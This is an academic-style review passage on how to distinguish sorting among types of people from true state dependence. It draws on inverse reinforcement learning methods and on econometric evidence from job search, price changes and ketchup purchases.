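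Other researchers avoided specifying the number of rewards in advance. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, link the demonstrations through a shared prior, a distribution that describes which rewards are plausible. They estimate a separate reward for each trajectory and do not group similar ones, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, do group them, using a Dirichlet process. A trajectory is more likely to join a group that is already large and whose reward explains it well, but it always has some chance of starting a new group, so the method estimates the number of groups along with the rewards.

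Choi and Kim compared these approaches on simulated driving by three agents with different rewards. They measured how much value an agent would lose, by its own reward, if it followed the best policy for the estimated reward.

| Method | Average number of groups found | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each trajectory | – | 0.52 |
| EM with up to three rewards | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM with up to six rewards | 3.1 | 0.89 |
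| Dirichlet process | 3.1 to 3.3 | 0.35 to 0.36 |

EM did worst when the researchers gave it the correct number of rewards. It found only 2.2 groups on average, so it must often have merged agents who wanted different things. Getting stuck near a poor starting guess would explain this, which is how Choi and Kim explain EM's erratic results in another test. Allowing more groups than necessary mostly avoided the problem. The loss from merging different agents was almost nine times the loss from ignoring the similarities between trajectories, which is direct evidence that pooling can do harm in IRL. But the experiment does not show whether the merged rewards depended falsely on the state.

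Newer methods relax other assumptions. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows the rewards to be nonlinear and their number to be unknown, but still requires known transition probabilities. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) first group the demonstrations by their features to give EM a better starting point. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) represents the rewards with neural networks, starts with more rewards than are likely to be needed, and merges those that lead to similar behavior.

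The EM method that Islam used to group students' demonstrations works with large continuous state spaces and needs no access to the environment. Islam also tested a method that divides each trajectory into segments and lets the reward change between them. This method predicted decisions better than methods with fixed rewards on one educational and three medical data sets. It can represent drifting types, but it can also hide true state dependence. If practice on one kind of problem changes what a student wants to do next, the analyst may conclude that the student switched type for unrelated reasons.

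Babeş-Vroman et al. and Choi and Kim use only the actions to calculate the probability that a trajectory came from a given reward. They leave out $\nu_\theta(s_1)$, the probability that a demonstrator of type $\theta$ would start where the trajectory starts. This is harmless if the researcher assigns the starting states at random, but if the demonstrators chose them, it can bring back much of the error that the types were supposed to remove.

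### The first recorded state

Most records begin after people of different types have already started choosing differently. Econometricians call this the initial conditions problem. In the two-type example, someone whose first recorded choice is a 1 has a 90 percent chance of being the 0.9 type. An analyst who takes that first choice as given and assumes that the types are equally common after either choice will find far more 1s after a first 1 than the assumed mix of types can explain. The obvious remaining explanation is that choosing option 1 makes people choose it again.

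With four recorded choices, this mistake makes the true model look worse than the pooled model. The table shows the average log-likelihood of the last three choices, given the first.

| Model | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| True types, with the correct link to the first choice | −1.25 |
| Pooled model, no types | −1.41 |
| True types, assumed unrelated to the first choice | −1.57 |

An analyst who compares these models under the mistaken assumption would reject the true choice probabilities in favor of a false entry cost of 3.03. Longer records help because later choices reveal each person's type regardless of how the record began. With six choices, the true types fit slightly better than the pooled model even under the mistaken assumption, but an analyst who estimates the effect of the last choice will still tend to overstate it.

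*A Computationally Practical Simulation Estimation Algorithm for Dynamic Panel Data Models* (Keane and Sauer, 2010) reviews the remedies. The simplest is to assume that each type's behavior has settled into a steady pattern, so that the model implies how often each type occupies each state. In the two-type example, this gives the correct probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for a first choice of 1. The assumption is often doubtful, for instance when survey respondents are young and still finding their first jobs.

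Heckman addressed the problem by adding a separate equation for the first state, with an unobserved part correlated with the unobserved part of later choices. This worked better than estimating a separate constant for each person, but Keane and Sauer note that it still produced biases of more than 10 percent in simulations. Wooldridge instead modeled how the distribution of types depends on the first observed choice. With only a few types and states, the analyst can estimate $\nu_\theta(s_1)$ for each type as part of the EM algorithm, as Kasahara and Shimotsu's likelihood allows. This would be easy to add to the IRL methods.

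Keane and Sauer simulate people's lives from before their first choice, so that the model generates the first recorded state. Because simulated histories rarely match a real record exactly, Keane and Sauer also assume that people sometimes misreport their choices, which gives every simulated history some chance of producing the observed record. The same approach handles gaps in the data, such as 1998, 2000 and 2002, when the Panel Study of Income Dynamics did not interview anyone.

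They used it to study married women's employment from 1994 to 2003. A model in which the whole work history matters fitted much better than the usual model, in which only the previous year matters. It also implied far less state dependence and a larger role for education, young children and husbands' income. So modeling the first state correctly is not enough if the analyst misrepresents how the past affects the present.

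### How much data the types require

If each person's record is too short, it may be impossible to identify the types even with data on an unlimited number of people. Suppose there are two types who choose between two options, and each type's choice probabilities can change over time but do not depend on earlier choices. With $T$ periods, the data provide $2^T - 1$ independent frequencies. There are $2T + 1$ unknowns: one share, plus a choice probability for each type in each period. Two periods provide only three frequencies for five unknowns, but three periods provide seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which Hall and Zhou proved in 2003 is enough.

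Three choices per person are enough only if the analyst knows that there are two types. Suppose 32 percent of people always choose option 1, 32 percent never do, and 36 percent choose it with probability 0.5. Records of up to three choices from this population have exactly the same frequencies as those in the two-type example. With four choices, the two populations differ, since 14 percent of people in this one choose each option twice, compared with 5 percent in the two-type example.

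Measured variables that change over time make it much easier to tell types apart if the types respond to them differently. When a price varies, for example, each sequence of prices produces its own set of frequencies. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that three periods can then be enough for more than two types. The variable must take at least as many values as there are types, and the types must respond to it in sufficiently different ways. In this simple case, they also assume that the last choice affects the present one only through the measured state, that any state can follow any other, and that all types face the same transition probabilities. A road network violates the assumption that any state can follow any other, because a driver can move directly from one stretch of road to only a few others.

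When the last choice can directly affect the next one, Kasahara and Shimotsu's result requires at least six periods, because neighboring choices are no longer independent evidence about type. Two choices on either side of a third are independent once the analyst holds the middle one fixed, so the analyst needs about twice as many periods to get the same amount of independent evidence. Models with a simpler structure may need fewer periods.

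Even with each type's choice probabilities, the analyst must choose an anchor action, and the same anchor may not suit every type. If one type in the two-type example disliked option 0, an analyst who set option 0's reward to zero for everyone would recover the difference between that type's two rewards but not their levels.

Real people may not fall into a few types. Ability may vary continuously, for example, and someone good at one occupation may be bad at another. Bunting proves that a short panel can still determine the whole distribution of such types, without any assumption about its shape. The main requirements are that at least one measured variable varies continuously and affects rewards, that rewards are linear in the measured variables, and that the shocks follow the extreme value distribution. The analyst must also know the discount factor and the reward of one option. If the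 number of types is finite, the same conditions determine that number, whereas Kasahara and Shimotsu's approach generally gives only a lower limit.

Bunting's conditions rule out types that change over time and types that face different transition probabilities. They replace the assumption that different mixtures of types always lead to different behavior, which economists had usually made without being able to test it. The analyst chooses a grid of possible types in advance and estimates the share of people at each point. Singer and Heckman used a similar method but also estimated the points' locations. Bunting applies the method to how long taxi drivers work and to labor supply. However, the proof assumes unlimited data. Singer and Heckman's simulations estimated the type distribution poorly, which suggests that with samples of ordinary size, analysts may be able to estimate how rewards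 depend on the state much better than they can estimate the types.

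## How much persistence is sorting in real data, and when corrections overshoot

In most studies that compare sorting with true state dependence in job finding and brand choice, sorting explains more of the persistence. Field experiments on hiring are the main exception, and their results conflict. A small estimate of true state dependence can also be wrong, because some methods that remove sorting remove real effects too.

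### Job finding

Among unemployed household heads in the United States from 2012 to 2019, 29 percent of those out of work for up to six months had a job a month later, compared with 13.5 percent of those out of work for longer. These figures come from *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects* (Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa, 2020).

Employers could cause part of this gap by avoiding people who have been unemployed for a long time. To test this, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent about 12,000 fictitious résumés to about 3,000 real job postings in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They randomly assigned whether each applicant had a job and, if not, how long the applicant had been unemployed, from 1 to 36 months. The share of applications that led to a callback for an interview fell from about 7 percent after one month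 of unemployment to about 4 percent after eight, then stayed roughly constant.

This is true state dependence, since only chance determined which résumés had long gaps. But sorting among real job seekers may be the reason it exists. Employers cannot see everything about an applicant, and they know that applicants rejected elsewhere tend to stay unemployed. They therefore treat a long gap as a sign of a weak applicant, which hurts good applicants who happen to have one. Kroft and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that the decline was steeper in cities where jobs were plentiful and a long search was more revealing. A gradual loss of skills would not easily explain that difference. If all job seekers were equally good, employers would have no such reason to avoid the long-term unemployed, so some of the true effect would disappear along with the sorting.

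Later experiments had different results. Farber, Silverman and von Wachter (2016), in *Determinants of Callbacks to Job Applications*, found no relationship between callbacks and time unemployed for experienced, college-educated women applying for administrative jobs. Age might explain the difference, since Kroft's applicants were 21 to 33 and Farber's were 35 to 58, and a gap might tell an employer less about someone with a long career. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2018), in *Whom Do Employers Want?*, tested this in 2017 with applicants from their early twenties to about 60. Callback rates did not vary with gaps of up to 24 weeks, but they fell from 11.6 percent at 24 weeks to 9.1 percent at 52. The pattern was similar at all ages, so age doesn't explain the disagreement. Job markets in the same eight cities were stronger in 2017 than during the earlier trial, which would fit Kroft's finding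 about plentiful jobs, but two trials are too few to establish this.

Callbacks may also fall by more than job finding does. An applicant who isn't called back loses a job only if the interview would have led to an offer, and employers who reject applicants because of long gaps may be the ones least likely to have hired them anyway.

Mueller and colleagues studied job finding using job seekers' own forecasts. In a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 948 unemployed people estimated their chance of finding work within three months. People who put their chance 10 percentage points higher were about 5 points more likely to find a job, a relationship that would not exist if everyone had the same chance. Earlier forecasts predicted later success about as well as current ones did, so many of the differences between people were lasting.

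From these relationships, the researchers calculated that heterogeneity explains at least half of the decline in job finding. Using a fuller model that allows people to misjudge their chances, they estimated the share at 84.7 percent, with a standard error of 36.4 percentage points. That estimate alone cannot rule out a much smaller share.

A larger data set gives a similar figure. Cederlöf and Roman (2025), in *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell*, used 2.4 million monthly reports of applications and interviews that Swedish job seekers filed to keep their unemployment benefits. Among everyone still unemployed, the chance of an interview fell by about 6 percent a month during the first year. Within each person's own spell of unemployment, it fell by about 0.8 percent a month. They attribute 86 percent of the decline to sorting and 14 percent to true dependence.

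A decline of 0.8 percent a month adds up to less than 6 percent between the first and eighth months. Kroft's experiment found a decline of about 45 percent over the same period, which is more than the Swedish decline of about 35 percent, even with sorting included. Different countries and measures could account for some of the gap. The experiment measured responses to each application, while the Swedish figure also depends on how many jobs people apply for and which ones. Real job seekers, unlike the experiment's fictitious ones, can respond to rejection by applying to less selective employers. But the Swedish method may also underestimate the true effect, and Zuchuat's simulations below show why.

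### Repeated spells and price changes

People who have been unemployed more than once provide another way to separate the two causes. In the earlier example of 10,000 unemployed people, half leave unemployment with probability 0.5 each period and half with probability 0.1. Suppose they all become unemployed a second time, with the same chances as before. After the first period of the second spell, 2,500 fast leavers and 4,500 slow leavers are still unemployed. Of these 7,000 people, 1,700 left their first spell in period 1, and 1,700 will leave their second spell in period 2. The numbers are equal because both count exits among the same people, whose chances do not change with time. The pooled hazard falls from 0.300 to 0.243 only because the first figure is calculated for all 10,000 people and the second for the 7,000 still unemployed.

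Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015), in *The Proportional Hazard Model*, used a general version of this comparison. As in the frailty model, they assumed that each person's hazard is proportional to a shared baseline hazard $\mu(t)$. Then, among people whose first spell lasts until at least $t_1$ and whose second lasts until at least $t_2$,

$$\frac{\text{number leaving the first spell at } t_1}{\text{number leaving the second spell at } t_2} = \frac{\mu(t_1)}{\mu(t_2)}.$$

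The analyst doesn't need to know how types are distributed, and can also test the assumption of proportional hazards. If the assumption holds, the ratio of the hazards at two points in the first spell should not depend on how long the second spell lasted. Alvarez and colleagues found that the ratio did depend on the second spell's length in both data sets they examined, US retail prices and Austrian employment records.

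They then simulated data from economic models that violate the assumption, to see how much this distorts the estimates. The method still came close to the true average change in individual hazards for price changes, but it vastly understated the role of heterogeneity in job finding. In the job-finding model, each person's hazard rises and then falls, and the peaks come at very different times, so no single pattern describes everyone.

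Mueller and colleagues report that a 2016 study by the same economists, also based on repeated spells, found positive true dependence in job finding, which would mean that each person's chances improve the longer they are unemployed. They point out that using repeated spells does not account for differences specific to one spell, such as how much a person had saved when it began. Those differences would tend to make each person's chances seem to fall, so they are unlikely to explain the positive result. Estimates of the true effect of unemployment on job prospects therefore range from strongly negative to positive, even though several methods give large estimates of sorting.

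For prices, the state is the time since a shop last changed the price of a product. In pooled data, the chance that a price changes in the next week (the hazard) falls the longer the price has stayed the same. In *Consistent Evidence on Duration Dependence of Price Changes*, Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer applied an estimator for repeated spells to weekly store data. Unobserved heterogeneity explained much of the fall in the pooled hazard, but the hazard common to all prices fell too. Even so, a model in which all firms are alike accurately predicted how the economy would respond to a change in monetary policy.

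### Brand choice

Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, studied 9,562 ketchup purchases by 996 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, from 1986 to 1988. Heinz accounted for 67 percent of all purchases, but for 79 percent of purchases by households whose previous ketchup purchase was Heinz. This 12-percentage-point difference is the brand's persistence.

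To divide persistence between its two causes, they first estimated the effect of the last purchase with conditional logit, which cancels out each household's tastes. They then calculated what share of households would buy a brand if all had bought it last time. The excess over the brand's actual share is the part due to true dependence, and differences in taste account for the rest. The table gives their estimates from histories of eight purchases, in percentage points.

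| Brand | Share of purchases | Persistence | Due to true dependence | Due to taste differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 66.7 | 12.3 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Hunt's | 15.6 | 16.7 | 2.3 | 14.4 |
| Del Monte | 12.2 | 21.9 | 1.3 | 20.6 |
| Store brand | 5.5 | 21.7 | 2.5 | 19.1 |

True dependence makes up at most 14 percent of any brand's persistence. For Heinz and Del Monte, it is not statistically different from zero.

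Earlier research attributed more to past purchases. Keane did so in 1997 using similar data, and Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi concluded in 2010 that an effect of past purchases remained after they allowed for a very flexible distribution of tastes. Both studies had to model that distribution instead of canceling tastes out, and simulations by Aguirregabiria and Carro show how much this can matter. They simulated four choices for each of 1,000 people whose tastes varied continuously, and set the true effect of the last choice to 1. The average estimate was 3.25 when they ignored differences in taste, 1.49 when they allowed for two types of people, and 1.01 when they canceled tastes out.

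The usual assumptions about the first recorded purchase can also bias the estimated effect of past purchases if they are wrong. According to *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity*, a 2020 study by Simonov, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi found that this bias can be more than twice the true effect, even with three or four years of shopping records.

The ketchup estimates are also limited because they leave out prices and assume that a given brand is equally habit-forming for every household. Browning and Carro's *Heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* used records of milk purchases covering more than 100 periods, long enough to study each household separately. Households differed both in their tastes and in how strongly past purchases affected them, and the two were related. If habits can vary this freely, ordinary purchase records may determine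 only a range for the true effect, as Kong, Dubé and Daljord concluded in 2022 for a very general model of brand choice.

### Too many types

Adding more types when two are too few can make the estimates much worse, as Baker and Melino show in *Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity*. They simulated spells resembling weekly unemployment data under nine combinations of types and duration dependence, then fitted three models to samples of three sizes, for a total of 81 experiments. The true effect of a measured variable was always 1.

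The table shows the average estimate of that effect when there were two types and each person's hazard fell with time. The fitted model let the hazard change freely every week for 20 weeks and every four weeks after that.

| Number of types in the model | 500 spells | 1,000 spells | 5,000 spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Two, the true number | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| As many as improve the fit | 4.12 | 3.67 | 2.77 |
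| As many as improve the fit enough to outweigh a penalty | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Singer and Heckman's estimator adds types until the fit stops improving. In these experiments, it gave worse results than ignoring types altogether. It adds types that do not exist, many with extreme hazards. Sorting among these false types would make the pooled hazard fall faster than it does in the data, so each person's estimated hazard rises with time to offset this. This biases the estimates toward positive duration dependence, usually along with an exaggerated effect of the measured variable.

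A close fit is weak evidence that the estimates are correct. In one sample of 500 spells, the estimated effect of the measured variable rose from 0.73 with one type to 1.74 with four, while the predicted chance that an average person's spell would last beyond 40 weeks rose only from 16 to 17 percent. The true chance was 18 percent. The bias also shrinks slowly as the sample grows. In related experiments with 100,000 spells and no true duration dependence, the estimate was still up to 13 percent too high when there were two types.

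The trouble came from combining flexible types with flexible duration effects. A model with only flexible types avoided it when the data had no duration dependence, as did a model with only flexible duration effects when everyone was alike. A penalty on additional types largely solved the problem in big samples. For each additional parameter, the penalty subtracts the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size from the log-likelihood. A new type adds two parameters, its hazard and its share, so with 5,000 spells it must raise the log-likelihood by at least 4.3. In small samples the penalty was too strict and left some sorting uncorrected.

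Heckman and Singer's estimator had changed the estimated duration dependence among unemployed workers from negative to positive, the sign that job-search theory predicts. Baker and Melino suggest that this bias may have caused the reversal.

### When the outcome ends the record

A fixed effect gives each person their own constant, so there is no need to choose a number of types. In a regression, this amounts to subtracting each person's average from their outcomes and comparing the remainders over time. Zuchuat (2025), in *Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search*, shows that this can create duration dependence when the outcome is connected to leaving the sample.

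If someone finds a job in the fourth month of unemployment, their record is 0, 0, 0, 1, where 1 marks the month of leaving. The best-fitting line through this record rises by 0.3 a month, whatever the person's real chances of finding a job were, because a 1 can only come last. People who are still unemployed when the survey ends have only zeros, so their slope is zero. The average slope is therefore positive.

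The correction overshoots even if there is no sorting to correct. If everyone has a constant hazard of 0.1 a month and the analyst follows them for up to 15 months, a regression with fixed effects and a linear time trend will show the hazard rising by about 2.1 percentage points a month. The hazard will seem to be 30 points higher in the last month than in the first.

Zuchuat simulated 1,000 people with different hazards 10,000 times, under three assumptions: individual hazards fell slightly with time, stayed constant, or rose slightly. The fixed-effects estimates rose with time in all three cases.

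A second simulation followed 500 job seekers who each made about ten applications a month. Employers called back about 5 percent of applications at first, and 30 percent of callbacks led to a job, which ended that person's record. Each person's callback rate fell with time. Fixed effects correctly recovered how the number of applications changed, because applying for more jobs in a given month had little connection with leaving the sample. The estimates for callbacks were far too high.

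Cederlöf and Roman use fixed effects for each spell, and their outcome is interviews, some of which lead to jobs. Any bias of this kind would make the estimated decline too small and the 86 percent attributed to sorting too large. They report that interviews are fairly frequent in their data and that the callback rate is largely constant within a spell, whereas in Swiss records interviews cluster near the end. This suggests the bias is weaker than in Zuchuat's simulation but doesn't rule it out.

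Zuchuat recommends controlling for measured differences between people instead. This worked well in the simulations when the control was each person's actual type, which nobody can observe in practice. Lalive and colleagues used measured controls in their study of the Swiss records. Cederlöf and Roman note that Lalive and colleagues called their analysis inconclusive because they could account for unobserved differences only imperfectly.

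The ketchup study does not have this problem, because buying Heinz doesn't remove a household from the data. But many demonstrations in IRL end with a particular action. For example, a reader of serialized fiction who leaves a story produces no more records for it. If an analyst used fixed effects to estimate how the chance of leaving changes from one episode to the next, later episodes would seem less engaging even if every reader's interest stayed the same.

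### Misrecorded choices

Heckman's evidence that married women's circumstances drift suggests that a model should allow for drift as well as fixed differences between women. When Hyslop allowed for both in a 1999 study of women's employment, the fixed differences became much less important. As a result, Hyslop could not reject the hypothesis that having children is unrelated to a woman's unobserved inclination to work.

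Keane and Sauer extended Hyslop's model in *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* (2009) to allow for errors in recorded employment status. A fairly small error rate was enough to overturn Hyslop's conclusions, and the data now overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis about children. One likely reason is that a single wrong entry in a steady work history looks like two real changes, leaving work and then returning. If 2 percent of entries are wrong, 18 percent of women who work for ten years in a row will have at least one false gap, which makes their inclination to work look less lasting than it is.

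Recording errors can also hide a true effect of past choices. In the earlier example where choosing option 1 doubles everyone's odds of choosing it again, the history 0011 is twice as common as 0101. An error in one entry can turn 0001 or 0111 into either of these histories, with equal probability. Most people have strong preferences, so steady histories like 0001 and 0111 are common, and misrecorded ones make up a large part of the few histories that the comparison uses. With half the people of each type and long-settled behavior, an error rate of 2 percent reduces the ratio from 2 to about 1.6. A rate of 5 percent reduces it to about 1.4, which would lead the analyst to underestimate the habit by more than half.

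### Habits that look like tastes

In IRL, an analyst can make the opposite mistake to the one in the two-type example. Suppose everyone is alike and has a real habit, so that each person chooses option 1 with probability 0.82 after a 1 and 0.18 after a 0. The analyst has trajectories of two choices each and assigns a type to every trajectory. Two types with no habit, who choose option 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, fit these data perfectly. Both explanations imply that 1,1 and 0,0 each make up 41 percent of trajectories, while 1,0 and 0,1 each make up 9 percent.

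The analyst would then wrongly conclude from the types that requiring everyone to take option 1 once has no lasting effect. Many people would keep choosing it for a while, so a government that followed the analyst's advice might reject a program that works.

Linking three choices by the same person would reveal this mistake. If types were fixed, 1,0,1 would be as common as 1,1,0, but the real habit makes 1,0,1 less than a quarter as common. Methods that assign types to trajectories rather than people cannot use evidence that spans several trajectories. If a driver tries country lanes on Monday and comes to prefer them by Friday, such a method can assign the two trips to different types, and its results then won't show that the driver's preference changed.

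Baker and Melino's results suggest a further risk in combining neural-network rewards with an unlimited number of types, since this also lets both explanations vary freely. In the fiction example, if the model included segments of very keen readers who don't exist, it would predict that hardly anyone leaves late in a story. It would then have to assign lower rewards to later episodes to match the readers who do leave. Choi and Kim's Dirichlet process discourages new groups, which may protect against this much as a penalty does. Their driving experiment did not test whether the method would detect a real habit.
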